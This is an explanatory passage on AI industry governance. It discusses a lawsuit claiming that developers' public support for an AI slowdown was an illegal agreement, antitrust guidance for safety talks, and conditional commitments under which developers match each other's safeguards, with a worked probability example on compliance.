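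On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, and public support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of one than a signed contract. But defending such a case is expensive even for a company that wins, so the suit could discourage executives from discussing joint restraint. It also shows that some customers may try to penalize developers for restraint rather than for breaking a safety promise.

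Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing test methods, which restricts nobody's products, from agreeing not to release models before a set date.

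### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional commitments, which bind a company only if its rivals commit too, could restrain several developers without requiring one of them to go first. A company with a strong reputation would then face less risk of punishment for abandoning a burdensome promise that its rivals never made.

Anthropic's old escape clause could only weaken its safeguards, but its 2026 policy contains a condition that could strengthen them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it.

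Two developers that start with weak safeguards and promise to match each other can still keep their word by doing nothing. For safeguards to improve, one of them has to move first, or both have to agree on a date and a standard. Companies can also dispute whether the cost condition is met, because one can say that a safeguard would be more expensive for it than for its rival.

Unequal reputational penalties still matter when laws add fines. Suppose three developers promise to delay a risky type of model as long as all three do so. Two would each keep the promise 90% of the time because they have strong reputations to lose, and the third would keep it 30% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all three will hold back 24% of the time. That would rise to just 30% if the two reliable developers always kept the promise, but to 65% if the third kept it 80% of the time. A fine that changes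 the behaviour of the developer with the weakest reputation would therefore help far more than another penalty on the most trusted one.

Each company also needs to know whether the others are complying. Brundage suggests that organisations could share information in small steps, with each disclosing more as the others do. Monitors could make this easier by checking whether a company has adopted a safeguard, without giving its competitors the technical details.

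Conditional commitments bring back the antitrust problem. If promises take effect only when every competitor accepts them, a plaintiff could call them an agreement among competitors. The risk is probably lower for a joint promise to run certain tests than for one to delay products. A government could remove much of this risk by requiring the measure by law, but the commitment would then no longer be voluntary.
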